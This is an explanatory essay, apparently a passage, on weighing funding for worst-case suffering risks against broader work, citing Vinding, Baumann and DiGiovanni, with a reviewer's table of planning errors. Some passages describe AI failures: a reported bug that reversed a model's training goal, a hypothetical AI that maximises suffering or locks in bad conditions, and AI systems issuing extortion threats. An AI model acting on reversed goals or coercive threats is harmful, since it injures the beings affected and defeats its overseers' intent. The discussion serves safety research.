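Vinding begins with an analogy to income and wealth. In 2019 the richest 1% of Americans received about 6% of all income, and the richest 20% received half. Wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the richest 1% owned 35% of it, the next 4% owned 27%, and the poorest 60% owned less than 5%. A tax collector with few staff could sensibly ignore the poorest 60%, but one who looked only at the richest 1% would miss almost two-thirds of the wealth. Likewise, a heavy tail gives us good reason to neglect the mildest scenarios, but much less reason to focus only on the very worst.

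The worst 1% may also be a varied set. The richest 1% of Americans are more than three million people who made their money in many industries. Word use is even more concentrated than wealth. In the Brown Corpus, a large sample of American English text, "the" accounts for about 7% of all words and "of" for 3.5%. Just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. Similarly, someone working to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would be focusing on a small share of everything that could go wrong, but would still have many scenarios to deal with.

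Some actions help with many of these sources at once, such as persuading more people to care about preventing suffering. Working on many sources also makes it possible to take the easiest opportunities in each. Vinding claims only that broad work could avert more suffering even if the tail is heavy.

A separate argument starts from uncertainty about which scenarios are worst. Vinding compares choosing one to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets with little idea which it is. The worst source of future suffering might be one that researchers now consider minor, or one that nobody has thought of. Broad research and a larger movement would help people find out. Vinding adds that people tend to be overconfident and to reason as if their favourite hypothesis were the only one, so they probably focus too narrowly.

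How much this matters depends on how well researchers can identify the most harmful scenarios. Suppose one of a hundred scenarios contains half of all expected harm and the others share the rest equally. A targeted grant removes 1% of the harm in one scenario, and a broad grant removes 0.1% of the harm in every scenario. The targeted grant averts more harm only if the funder has at least a 19% chance of picking the worst scenario. Random guessing gives a 1% chance, but a funder with a good argument could reach 19%.

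Uncertainty can also shrink the apparent advantage of worst-case work over other work. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, Baumann compares an intervention that would probably spare a billion beings from suffering with one that would probably spare a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that the second also spares a billion, the first is only about ten times as good in expectation. The ratio would be the same if the first spared 10⁵⁰ beings and the second had a 10% chance of matching it.

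In the standard example, emergency institutions that soften ordinary failures might also help in the worst cases. If there were a 10% chance that softening ordinary failures does as much good as worst-case work, its value would rise from 0.002 to 0.5 units, and the advantage of worst-case work would fall from about 2,500 times to ten. But if the chance were one in a million, the advantage would hardly change.

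### The case for specific scenarios

In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni says that a focus on worst cases rests on two assumptions. The first is that a fairly small set of factors, which people today can influence, accounts for much of the expected suffering. The second is that steering the worst futures towards the median would avert many times more suffering than steering the median future towards one with no suffering. DiGiovanni finds this plausible, partly because later generations may well eliminate disease and poverty without our help, whereas powerful AI with bad goals could lock in terrible conditions before they can act.

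Targeted work also has fewer ways to backfire, because it changes fewer things. But it relies on a specific model of how the harm would happen, and that model may leave out something crucial.

Something like a near miss has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible. A similar mistake in an AI trained to reduce suffering could make it maximise suffering instead. DiGiovanni therefore favours research into AI designs that make near misses less likely. Possible safeguards include automatic checks for reversed goals and separate teams that specify the same goal independently.

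The best-known proposal for dealing with threats is the surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld came up with it in 2016 and Baumann first published it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Alice worries that Bob will extort resources from her by threatening to make people suffer. She changes her goals so that she also cares about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a platinum sphere of a specific size. If Bob threatens to make the sphere instead and carries out the threat, nobody suffers.

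Alice may still hand over resources, which may make Bob more powerful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* therefore presents the idea as a solution to only one part of the problem, the harm from threats that someone carries out. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes private information as another obstacle. The two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is, so Alice can't be sure that Bob will target the sphere.

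The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda for safe Pareto improvements includes surrogate goals and a related idea, simulated conflict. Two AI systems might each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before seeing the other's commitment. If they had agreed to accept the result of a simulated war whenever bargaining failed, they could avoid a real one without having to agree on what was fair or lower their demands.

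The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such agreements, and to study when AI systems would have an incentive to accept the agreements. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep the option open, and to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research.

The agenda concedes that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, which could greatly reduce the value of working on them. In the example with a tail share of 90%, suppose such agreements could prevent conflicts that account for 30 of the tail's 90 units, and AI systems would adopt them in 80% of cases without this work. The work could then affect only the other 20%, or at most 6 units, which is less than the 10 units outside the tail. It might also backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have supported cooperation, or by leading AI systems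 to demand more because they expect conflict to be less harmful.

### A significant fraction for the worst cases

Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, but doesn't give a percentage. Baumann compares this to how police forces tend to spend a large part, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes.

In the standard example, Baumann's rough guess about the spread of future suffering implied that a worst-case failure is about 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. With that ratio and the same diminishing returns as before, a funder with 20 grants to make should give about 12 to worst-case work, four to prevention and four to softening ordinary failures. If worst-case work is only half as effective as assumed, it should get eight grants and the other two should get six each. Both splits fit Baumann's recommendation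 well. Giving worst-case work 18 of the 20 grants makes sense only if the severity ratio is far higher or the work is far more effective.

### When humanity could also prevent suffering

Most discussions of s-risks consider only the suffering that human civilisation might cause. In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (Center for Reducing Suffering), Vinding and Baumann argue that humanity could also prevent suffering on the same scale. If other civilisations exist, some of them may cause s-risks, and humanity's descendants might stop them or settle the same regions of space first. Humanity's effect on total suffering could therefore be enormous in either direction.

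They compare this to one person's effect on animal suffering. A typical person adds to it by eating meat, but some people reduce it by campaigning for animals. For humanity, they expect the harmful tail to be larger, especially if no other civilisation ever appears within reach.

The second tail can reverse the sign of an intervention. Consider a funder who cares only about suffering and is deciding whether to help prevent human extinction. Vinding and Baumann quote an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that other civilisations will already have settled 95% of the reachable universe when humanity's descendants arrive. Without humanity, others would eventually settle about 70% of the remaining 5%, and the rest would stay empty. If humanity causes h units of suffering in each percentage point of the universe that it settles, and the others cause a, human survival changes total suffering by

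5h − 3.5a.

A funder who ignored other civilisations would count only the 5h and oppose human survival. If all civilisations are equally bad, human survival adds only 1.5h. If the others cause more than about 1.43 times as much suffering as humanity in the same space, preventing human extinction reduces total suffering.

Reducing h helps whatever the value of a. Vinding and Baumann therefore favour work that improves human values and cooperation, which seems beneficial in both tails. They suggest that the quality of a civilisation may matter more than whether it survives.

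Nearly every step in this argument is speculative. Nobody knows whether other civilisations exist within reach, whether they would spread or how much suffering they would cause. Finnveden's percentages also depend on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories on which more observers exist. The argument doesn't justify cancelling a grant, but it is a reason to prefer grants whose value doesn't depend on whether other civilisations exist or how they would behave.

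Even without aliens, it can be unclear whether an effort would reduce s-risks or increase them. DiGiovanni doubts that general work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, reliably reduces s-risks. Such work could cause the near misses that worried Gloor, or give a cruel ruler control of a powerful AI. Even persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could backfire if their descendants then created those beings in huge numbers and many had miserable lives.

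Advocacy can also cancel out. If one group lobbies against space exploration to prevent suffering and another lobbies for it, both may waste money they could have saved by compromising.

### Checking a plan

In a plan for dividing money between worst-case work and other work, the arithmetic is usually the most reliable part. The speculative parts are the list of scenarios, the harm and probability assigned to each, and the fraction of that harm a grant would prevent. A reviewer can look for the following errors.

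| Error | How it shows in the plan |
|---|---|
| Using the tail share to set the budget | The worst cases contain 90% of the harm and so get 90% of the money, with no estimate of what the money would change. |
| Ignoring diminishing returns | Twenty grants have exactly twenty times the benefit of one. |
| Counting the same harm twice | Worst-case grants keep their full value however much prevention succeeds. |
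| Mistaking a small percentage for a short list | "The worst 1%" turns into one or two named scenarios without an argument. |
| Crediting a narrow grant with the whole tail | A grant for research on threats gets credit for reducing near misses as well. |
| Crediting broad work with effects everywhere | Small benefits appear in every scenario, with no mechanism for any of them. |
| Overlooking what would happen anyway | There is no estimate of what other funders, AI companies or AI systems would do without the grant. |
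| Leaving out backfire | Every effect on the list is good. |
| Counting uncertainty that no grant can change | The tail share drops sharply once the reviewer removes uncertainty about the size of the universe. |
| Inventing probabilities | Many scenarios have the same round figure, and splitting one scenario into two raises the total. |
| Trusting the highest estimate | The top grant also has the weakest evidence, and nobody has adjusted its estimate downwards. |
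| Changing the decision rule between grants | A one-in-a-million chance counts in full for one grant and as zero for another. |
| Relying on a single guess | A modest change to one input reverses the ranking, but the plan gives only one value for it. |
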